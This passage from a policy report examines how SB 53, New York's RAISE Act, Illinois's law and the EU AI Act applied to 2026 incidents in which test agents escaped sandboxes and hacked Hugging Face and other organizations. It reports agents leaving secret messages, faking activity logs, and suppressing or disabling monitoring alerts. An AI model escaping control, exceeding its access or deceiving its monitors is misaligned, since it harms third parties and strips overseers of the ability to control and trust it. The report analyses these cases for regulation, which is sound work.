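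Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. Neither is a claim under SB 53, although in principle the state could argue that a breach of SB 53 was one of the unlawful practices.

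Much of the suit overlaps with SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, stonewalling investigators and discouraging employees from speaking up, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and that the company would keep working with the office. No court has ruled on the claims.

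Under the older Unfair Competition Law, the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum fine under SB 53. But the court might count a misleading statement that reached many people as many violations. The older law also offers remedies that SB 53's penalty clause does not. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

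An SB 53 claim might also have been hard to prove. To show that OpenAI broke its own framework, the state would need to identify a specific promise that the company failed to keep. The closest one in the May document is in a list of security measures, which says OpenAI runs models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, "with restricted egress by default", meaning limited access to the outside. The attack came less than two months later. Bonta calls the testing environment "flawed and exploitable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but OpenAI could answer that it kept its promise by running a sandbox, even though its agents broke out of it.

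The suit suggests that a company's legal risk in California depends less on SB 53 than on what it tells the public. Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, and the Unfair Competition Law covers promises in both legal and voluntary documents. Separating the two therefore protects a company less than it might hope. Federal preemption would also protect it less, because the White House's March framework would have left states their general laws against fraud, and a company that escaped SB 53 could still face a suit like this one.

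### The first-year assessments

In November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* that the law "falls far short" of protecting the public from catastrophic risks and should not become the national standard.

The Carnegie Endowment's assessment a year later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), was more favorable. The report, written by a team led by Scott Singer, treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and the government checks what they claim. The report's list of unfinished work suggests that the checking is less developed. According to the report, California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and more information about serious incidents, and it must prepare for AI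 systems that automate AI research. Officials must also decide which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

Several people behind the report have a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, helped lead the working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser has moved to OpenAI. These ties are a reason to discount the report's praise, but they make the admitted gaps more credible.

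OpenAI has changed its position since it lobbied against SB 53. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published on June 3, it proposed a federal framework that builds on the "emerging consensus" in state laws on frontier AI. The next day, Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill. OpenAI may have found that complying with SB 53 cost little. It may also have preferred one mild national law to the stricter ones that other states or Congress might pass.

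## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents: conduct the laws did not reach

In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered outside organizations' computer systems, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. In the best-known case, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. SB 53 had required developers to report critical safety incidents to California since January, but state officials concluded that this attack was not one.

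### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. The deadline for reporting one is 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk, in the law's sense of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion, materializes and causes harm.
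3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody and did limited damage, which rules out the first three. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the fourth in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, and found every part of it uncertain.

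They thought deception was arguable. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and looked for stolen answers to the test they were taking, but they may simply have used every means available. In July, outsiders could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Deception became much easier to argue in late August. The evaluation group METR reported then that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

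Sources disagree about how far the exclusion for evaluations reaches. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states flatly that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability. The exclusion more clearly fits an April test of Anthropic's Mythos model, which KQED also describes, because a researcher had challenged that model to escape from an isolated system.

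Arnold and Llerena considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest requirement to meet. The attack was far from causing mass casualties, and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk somewhat. There is still a reasonable case that the attack met the requirement, since it was both an escape from the developer's control and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, two of the dangers that SB 53 names. But the law sets no baseline for measuring the increase, and the developer, which has an obvious interest in not reporting, is the first to judge whether a report is due.

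Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified to the State Assembly's privacy committee on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, so his conclusion may not hold for the facts that emerged later.

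Another OpenAI incident comes closer to the fourth category. In early October the company reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' account of California's lawsuit. If agents did this during ordinary internal work, the evaluation exclusion would not apply, and the case would depend on whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident to the state, because incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential.

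Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that the law requires a company to establish that a model deceived it and that catastrophic risk has grown before it owes a report, although reports are meant to help officials find out such things. Even a mandatory report needs little more than a date and a short summary. They would base the duty to report on whether an event was unexpected, showed dangerous abilities or exposed a security failure.

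A wider reporting duty could punish the firms that look hardest for problems, since a firm that never investigates has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this and suggest minimum standards for assessments and periodic reports that combine several incidents. New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so companies have no reason to prefer one state's law to another's on this point.

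Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the hearing that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark shows how little a legislator overseeing the law could find out about how it was working, though it is not evidence of a violation.

### Who disclosed the incidents, and when

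No law required any of the four firms to tell the public about the break-ins. KQED contrasts this with California's data breach rules, which require a hacked company to disclose the breach. Under those rules, Hugging Face could have had to make a public disclosure if the attackers had taken personal data, but OpenAI, whose agents did the hacking, did not have to.

| Firm and incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who made it public |
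|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI: German wiki site | Spring | Early September | Reuters |
| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Meta: outside systems | Months before Meta disclosed it | Days after OpenAI's announcement | Meta |
| Google: outside systems | 2026 | By mid-November | A newspaper, then Google |

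The April date for Anthropic comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Most of OpenAI's disclosures came after someone else had discovered the incidents. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company says it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face had published an account of the attack by July 16, and OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long once it knew its agents were responsible.

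The German case is more revealing because OpenAI could choose whether to disclose it. In the spring, its agents hijacked a dormant wiki site. Company officials knew and decided not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. After Reuters broke the story, OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it.

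Governments also sometimes had to wait to learn of intrusions. OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's account of the lawsuit. OpenAI told Australia about the intrusion into a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program, weeks after learning of it. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that in late September, after reviewing its models' activity, OpenAI disclosed that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

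Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases within days of OpenAI's announcement, and apparently no outsider had exposed either. This is the main evidence against the view that firms disclose incidents only when caught. Both may still have feared discovery, since reporters and officials were by then asking every large developer about similar incidents, and the affected organizations might have found traces of their own. But Anthropic's cases went back to April, so a policy of prompt disclosure cannot explain why it waited until July either.

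The threat of penalties under existing law explains less. California's reporting duty had not changed since January. The European Commission gained its power to fine three days after Anthropic's announcement, but firms can meet the EU's reporting duty without telling the public. Fear of a stricter law or an investigation probably mattered more, but the attack increased that fear, so their effects are hard to separate.

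The table also omits any incident that a firm kept secret and nobody discovered. KQED warned in late July that the silence of Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers did not mean they had nothing to report. Meta disclosed a case within days, Google later confirmed one, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported an incident months after it happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

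On September 16, less than two weeks after the Reuters story, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a voluntary system for disclosing such behavior. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety leaders decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those in which the company may need to notify outsiders, have no fixed timetable. A second Hugging Face attack would presumably be a complex case, so the targets apply mainly to less serious incidents.

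The framework does go beyond SB 53, because it covers misbehavior that injures nobody and makes reports of it public. OpenAI published six reports on the first day. The oldest concerned an event from October 2025, which the company took eleven months to disclose, though no law required it to. OpenAI cautioned that the reports were individual examples and did not show how often its models misbehave.

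Voluntary disclosure also let OpenAI decide what outsiders could examine. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report was a valuable account of what the agents did, but it could not establish whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier, which is the question a regulator would care about most.

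### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", and to strengthen security throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls. The proposal defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

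That definition fits the Hugging Face attack closely. It might not fit the German wiki case, because the wiki may have held nothing confidential, or an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, because the definition refers to third parties. OpenAI's request concentrated on monitoring and security, whereas Hugging Face's chief executive had called on August 3 for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

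OpenAI said it wanted to raise "the safety and security bar across the industry". Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, gave a less generous explanation in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He argued that monitoring would require staff, technology and internal committees, which large companies can afford and newer ones often cannot, so the requirements could form a "moat" around OpenAI. OpenAI had made much the same point in a 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, when it was arguing for fewer state rules.

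Kimura's argument is weaker if the new duties, like most of SB 53's, apply only to large frontier developers, because start-ups would then be exempt. The cost would still matter for rivals above the revenue threshold. To use invented numbers, if monitoring cost $100 million a year whatever the company's size, it would take 0.25 percent of revenue at a developer with $40 billion and 10 percent at one with $1 billion. If the larger firm already pays for monitoring, the law adds nothing to its costs.

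The same calculation supports OpenAI's stated reason. The company said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power, and by then it had paused some training. A firm that accepts those burdens alone loses ground to rivals that don't, so it would want a common rule even if its concern for safety were sincere. Kimura himself said both motives could be true. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not said whether it would monitor models in training if California declined to act. A promise to monitor them regardless would have made its concern for safety more convincing.

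OpenAI already supported state AI laws before the attack, which also complicates the idea that the attack converted it. It had supported SB 53 after Newsom signed it, and had backed stronger versions in New York and Illinois. In June, it had proposed building a federal law on the states' rules, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become the national standard. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, found OpenAI's professed support for SB 53 "a little funny" given its earlier conduct, but he welcomed its acknowledgment that a model can be dangerous before release.

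The August request fits the regulatory-threat explanation fairly well. OpenAI was facing legislative hearings and growing demands for compulsory disclosure and outside audits. Asking for a monitoring rule that matched work it was already doing was an easy way to influence whatever came next.

### Audits and older laws

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the California legislature's session. On September 9, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. He also signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, CBS News reported.

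The vetoed SB 1047 would have required both audits and kill switches. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill and was running for Congress, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in that conclusion, but the bill's yearly outside audits would at least have given someone other than OpenAI a reason to examine OpenAI's testing environment beforehand. Auditing does not by itself settle which incidents a company must report. Newsom's office responded to the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

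When Attorney General Rob Bonta announced his investigation of OpenAI, he said he was monitoring the industry's compliance with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. That list does not include SB 53. Shopifreaks also reports that Bonta approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. The agreement gives California leverage over OpenAI that it does not have over Anthropic, Google or Meta, so OpenAI's legal exposure in the state extends beyond SB 53.

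In his November complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That resembles an SB 53 violation, but he sued only for unfair competition and public nuisance. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, Bonta treats as deceptive both false statements about safety and the agents' use of impersonation and stolen credentials. He counts the owners of the attacked systems and the public as victims. Most of the other state suits focus on harm to ChatGPT's users.

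This approach covers conduct that SB 53 misses, because a nuisance claim doesn't require deaths or a billion dollars in damage. But it is slow and uncertain, and the court order Bonta wants is rather vague. Some other states have asked for specific disclosure rules, or for OpenAI to stop developing new models until outsiders verify its safeguards.

The investigation obtained information that voluntary disclosure had not, notably OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control, though IBTimes UK notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling, saying it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If Bonta's description is accurate, the company's response is hard to reconcile with the September framework's emphasis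 on openness. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that fifteen states led by Iowa were also seeking information from OpenAI.

### Does the EU Act cover models under test?

The EU's reporting duty is broader than California's, but it is also unclear whether it covers these incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the question as whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

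A developer could argue that the exemption clearly covers an unreleased model under test, and that a narrower reading would discourage the tests that reveal dangerous abilities. The Commission could answer that a test stops being internal once the model is operating on someone else's servers, whatever the developer intended. It could also point out that only one of the two models OpenAI first named in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a product, so the exemption would be harder to claim for it. A broad exemption would also mean that firms had the fewest legal duties when their models were most dangerous. OpenAI, for example, had switched off the safety filters for its test.

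The Commission has questioned developers without waiting for this issue to be settled. According to Uuk, in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the firms had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about effects in the EU may help it establish that the Act applies, and the hijacked German site is an obvious candidate for such an effect.

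Both firms reported their incidents to the AI Office. They had good reason to do so even if they doubted that the Act applied, because a short report takes little work and an EU fine could be very large. California's precise definition gave OpenAI grounds not to file a report there on the Hugging Face incident, but the uncertain scope of the EU's rules and their much larger penalty seem to have persuaded it to report to the AI Office. If the Commission opens formal proceedings, the firms will have a strong incentive to argue that the Act does not cover models under test.

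## New York's RAISE Act: a law that firms knew was coming

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident that kept the Hugging Face attack out of California's mandatory reports. The legislature passed a much broader version in June 2025, which gave developers about eighteen months' notice. Until the final text was settled in early 2026, they had reason to lobby against the law or to behave well in the hope of a milder one. After that, they could only prepare for it, and a firm that feared only penalties would do so no earlier than it had to.

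### From the June text to the final one

Two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, sponsored the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. She signed on condition that the legislature pass amendments she had already negotiated, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The legislature passed the amendments on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed them on March 27, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

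The amendments repealed the original article and replaced it with one modeled on SB 53. The table compares the New York State Senate's published texts of the June bill, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the final version.

| Point | June 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train models above 10^26 operations | A model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue |
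| Harm covered | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk of such harm | The firm describes its own safeguards and must follow its description |
| Release | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of such harm | No ban |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
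| Unredacted safety document | State officials can see it on request | The firm keeps it for five years |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 |

Summaries of the Act disagree about the penalties, probably because some legal databases still show the June version. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026), for example, lists the $10 million and $30 million figures, while section 1427 of the final text sets the lower ones. Three violations at the maximum penalty would cost a firm $7 million under the final text, compared with $70 million under the June bill and $3 million in California.

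Dropping the two safety duties matters more than reducing the fines. Under the June bill, a court could have asked whether a company's safeguards were good enough and whether it should have released a model. Under the final Act, as under SB 53, the state can mostly ask whether the company published what it had to and did what it promised.

The June bill also defined a reportable incident more broadly. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of a developer's technical controls, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass harm. The Hugging Face attack fits both descriptions fairly well. The developer would not have had to establish that its model had deceived it. With a 90-day start, the bill would have taken effect on March 19, 2026, almost four months before the attack. OpenAI could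 still have argued that the attack did not show a higher risk of mass harm, but its case for not reporting would have been much weaker than in California.

Hochul's objection had some merit, though. The June bill did not define "unreasonable risk", and its list of incidents included any "unauthorized use of a frontier model", which might have left companies unsure how to treat fairly ordinary misuse. Courts have had a long time to work out what "reasonable" means in accident cases, but not in cases about frontier models. She also wanted New York's law to match California's, and the statement announcing her signature, the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, describes the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

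Replacing the spending test with a revenue test changed which firms face the strictest rules. The June bill would have imposed all its duties on a start-up that had spent $300 million on training and earned $50 million a year. Under the final Act, the same start-up must provide a basic report with each release and report incidents, but the attorney general's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. The final Act also drops the June bill's clause on distillation, which covered smaller models trained on the output of larger ones if the computing cost more than $5 million.

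The final Act sets no minimum training cost, so a rich company cannot avoid the law by finding a cheap way to train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

### Where New York still goes beyond California

New York kept the June bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The clock starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has, so a company can't extend the deadline by investigating slowly. But the deadline applies to the same small set of events as California's.

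The bigger difference is who runs the law. New York set up an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside its Department of Financial Services and gave it power to make rules. DIGIT may add reporting or publication duties that serve safety and transparency, such as follow-up information after an incident or copies of companies' safety frameworks. It probably could not change the definition of an incident, because that is in the statute. In California, officials can only recommend changes to the legislature. A developer that annoys New York's regulators could face new duties without a vote by lawmakers, so it has more reason to do somewhat better than the minimum.

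Every three months, large developers must summarize the risks from models they use internally, unless DIGIT agrees to a different schedule. California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule itself.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of DIGIT's costs. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The Act forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, but the specific penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The attorney general could arguably also treat a missing statement as a failure to submit a required document, which carries the $1 million penalty.

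Unlike California's law, the final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections and does not require an anonymous reporting channel for staff. Attorney General Letitia James's office did publicize a portal for tech workers who have information about dangerous or illegal AI development (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

The state set up this system late. On September 21, 2026, a little over three months before the law's start date, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, previously head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. Staff from the financial regulator were already working on the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The registration portal opened on November 10, and a week later James announced a unit to enforce the Act, as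 EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. A new center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts the center's funding at $55 million in donations and capital. The center could give DIGIT's small office technical help it lacks, if companies let the center examine their systems.

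### Lobbying and the campaign against Bores

The clearest response to New York's law was political. When Hochul signed it, Bores, its sponsor, claimed to have defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". He named no companies and was not a neutral source. The final text is much closer than the June bill to what an industry opponent would have wanted, but that could also be because Hochul wanted to match California.

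The later spending is much better documented. Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district, and the AI industry spent heavily on both sides of the June 23, 2026 Democratic primary. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political action committee that says it wants Congress to take the lead on AI rules, had spent $7.6 million against him by mid-June. The committee's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to support Bores, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million.

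Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 35 percent to 39. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* put the final spending against him at more than $8 million, and the total from AI-related committees at over $27 million. The committees backing him spent well over twice as much as Leading the Future, so the side with the larger AI budget lost. Lasher was the favorite anyway, with the support of Hochul, whom he had served as policy director, and of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent at least $10 million on his behalf.

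The campaign against Bores was probably aimed at future laws. Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI, and Transformer compared the strategy to that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. The campaign could not have been about the RAISE Act's fines, because Leading the Future spent more on this one race than a developer would owe for three violations at the full rate, and the Act's final text was settled before the primary.

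This is as much a response to regulatory threat as safety work is. In the earlier model, a campaign against a bill's sponsor lowers p, the probability of a rule, and lobbying for amendments lowers K, the cost of complying with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sees a 40 percent chance that other states will copy New York's June bill, which would cost it $100 million a year. The expected cost is $40 million. Extra safety work costing $15 million might reassure legislators enough to cut the chance to 30 percent, but that would save only $10 million, so the firm wouldn't do it for that reason. A $5 million political campaign with the same effect would be worth paying for.

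The campaign also reduces what the firm gains from later safety work. Safety work that removes a quarter of the threat saves the firm $10 million when the chance of a law is 40 percent, but only $7.5 million once the campaign has cut that chance to 30 percent. A strong legal threat can therefore produce little safety effort if campaigning is a cheaper way to reduce the threat. Campaigning and safety work can also reinforce each other, because legislators are more likely to believe a company with a good safety record.

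The money spent in support of Bores does not fit a model in which every firm wants fewer rules. A developer that already does most of what a law would require has a low K, and it gains if the law forces competitors to spend as much. Anthropic may also believe that the rules are needed, and its spending is consistent with either motive. OpenAI had publicly backed state laws in New York and Illinois before the Hugging Face attack, but its president, Brockman, helped fund the committee opposing the New York law's sponsor. Brockman donated in his own right, though, so the spending is weaker evidence about OpenAI than Anthropic's contributions are about Anthropic.

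There is little sign so far that the campaign deterred other states. Illinois enacted its law the next month, California passed its bills on AI auditors in September, and Hochul said that New York might look into requiring a "kill switch" for AI systems. But if the campaign scared legislators out of introducing bills, there would be no record of it. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies involved.

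### Preparing for January 2027

Developers' preparations for the Act are harder to find than their political spending. No firm is confirmed to have registered early, published a document or changed a safety practice because of the Act. The Paypers' report on the portal names OpenAI and Anthropic as firms that must register but does not mention either having done so. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide that covers events up to mid-November, names no registered firm either. A developer may have registered or revised a policy without attracting attention. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so outsiders will eventually be able to check who has registered.

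Waiting would be sensible even for a firm that intended to comply fully, because the portal opened only seven weeks before the deadline and registering early brings no benefit. Anthropic and xAI had likewise left their California frameworks until the last two weeks before SB 53 took effect.

Firms also had little left to prepare. New York and California require identical frameworks and release reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so a developer that complied with SB 53 in January 2026 had done most of the work for New York's law a year early. OpenAI and xAI had promised in their 2026 frameworks to report incidents by the legal deadline, without giving a number of days. That wording covers both New York's 72 hours and California's 15 days, so neither company needs to revise it.

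The lack of visible preparation is therefore weak evidence against the threat explanation. The June bill would have been a far better test, because no other state required companies to withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If developers had tightened their release rules while that bill awaited Hochul's signature and relaxed them after the amendments, the threat would have been the obvious explanation. Meta did publish its softer framework on April 7, 2026, eleven days after Hochul signed the amendments, but the timing is probably a coincidence. The framework closely follows SB 53, the amendments had been public since January, and Meta was about to release its first Muse model.

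### Illinois and the audits due in 2028

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 with requirements similar to California's and New York's. From 2028, it also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year of whether they are complying with their safety obligations. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, and California's SB 53 has no comparable check on whether a company follows its framework.

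It is unclear whether any developer has begun such audits ahead of the date. Several firms already arrange outside testing of their models, but that would not count as an early start. A tester who measures whether a model can help build a weapon does not check whether the company followed its own rules before releasing it. The METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face attack came closer, but it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, which a compliance auditor would have to examine.

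A company has good reason to hold a trial audit in 2027, because the first required audit will probably cover that year's records, and poor records cannot be fixed afterward. It also has reason to avoid a trial audit, or at least keep it private. If the audit found broken promises, an attorney general could use it as a list of violations, and California's suit already accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies. The risk is greatest for the firms that most need a trial audit. Because of this legal risk, publishing one in 2027 would be better evidence of a developer's commitment than registering in New York or publishing another framework.

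## Safety pledges that no law required: what firms dropped and what they added

No law would require a developer to publish a trial audit in 2027. Since 2023, developers have promised many other safety measures that no law required, some to governments and some in their own safety policies. If the threat of legal action drives safety effort, firms should have let these promises lapse after the federal retreat, because doing so would carry little legal risk.

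### Promises made to governments

The first pledges came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included having people attack their models to find dangerous behavior, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could do. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect, but the White House created no way to check whether they did.

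Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from outside whether companies had kept their pledges. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a yes only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the question described. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places.

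On the three questions about protecting model weights, the 16 companies averaged only 17 percent, or 8 yeses out of a possible 48. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight. Low scores may partly reflect secrecy, since companies have good reason not to describe their defenses. Some of the 16 also hardly develop models of their own.

The scores stop three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order, so they are a baseline and cannot show the effect of the retreat. Companies had documented only about half of what they had promised, even with an interested White House and a real prospect of federal rules. The revocation left the commitments in place. Scoring documents from 2025 and 2026 on the same 30 questions would show whether companies kept their commitments less well afterward.

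The Seoul pledge of May 2024 is a better test, because the safety frameworks it promised were due in February 2025, just after the retreat began. More than 16 companies had made the pledge, according to Anthropic's statement on that month's AI summit in Paris. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and Meta published one a week before the summit. Mistral missed the deadline, and xAI had only a draft. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Even if all twelve had made the Seoul pledge, at least four signers still had nothing comparable a year after the deadline.

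Meta published its first framework two weeks after federal pressure ended, which counts against the idea that this pressure produced the frameworks. In its Paris statement, Anthropic asked governments to enforce the transparency of such plans, which suggests it was not trying to avoid rules.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Firms could easily publish safety frameworks while no model was close to the danger thresholds in them, but keeping the promises became harder as models improved. Anthropic, which had written the first framework, revised its promise more openly than any other firm.

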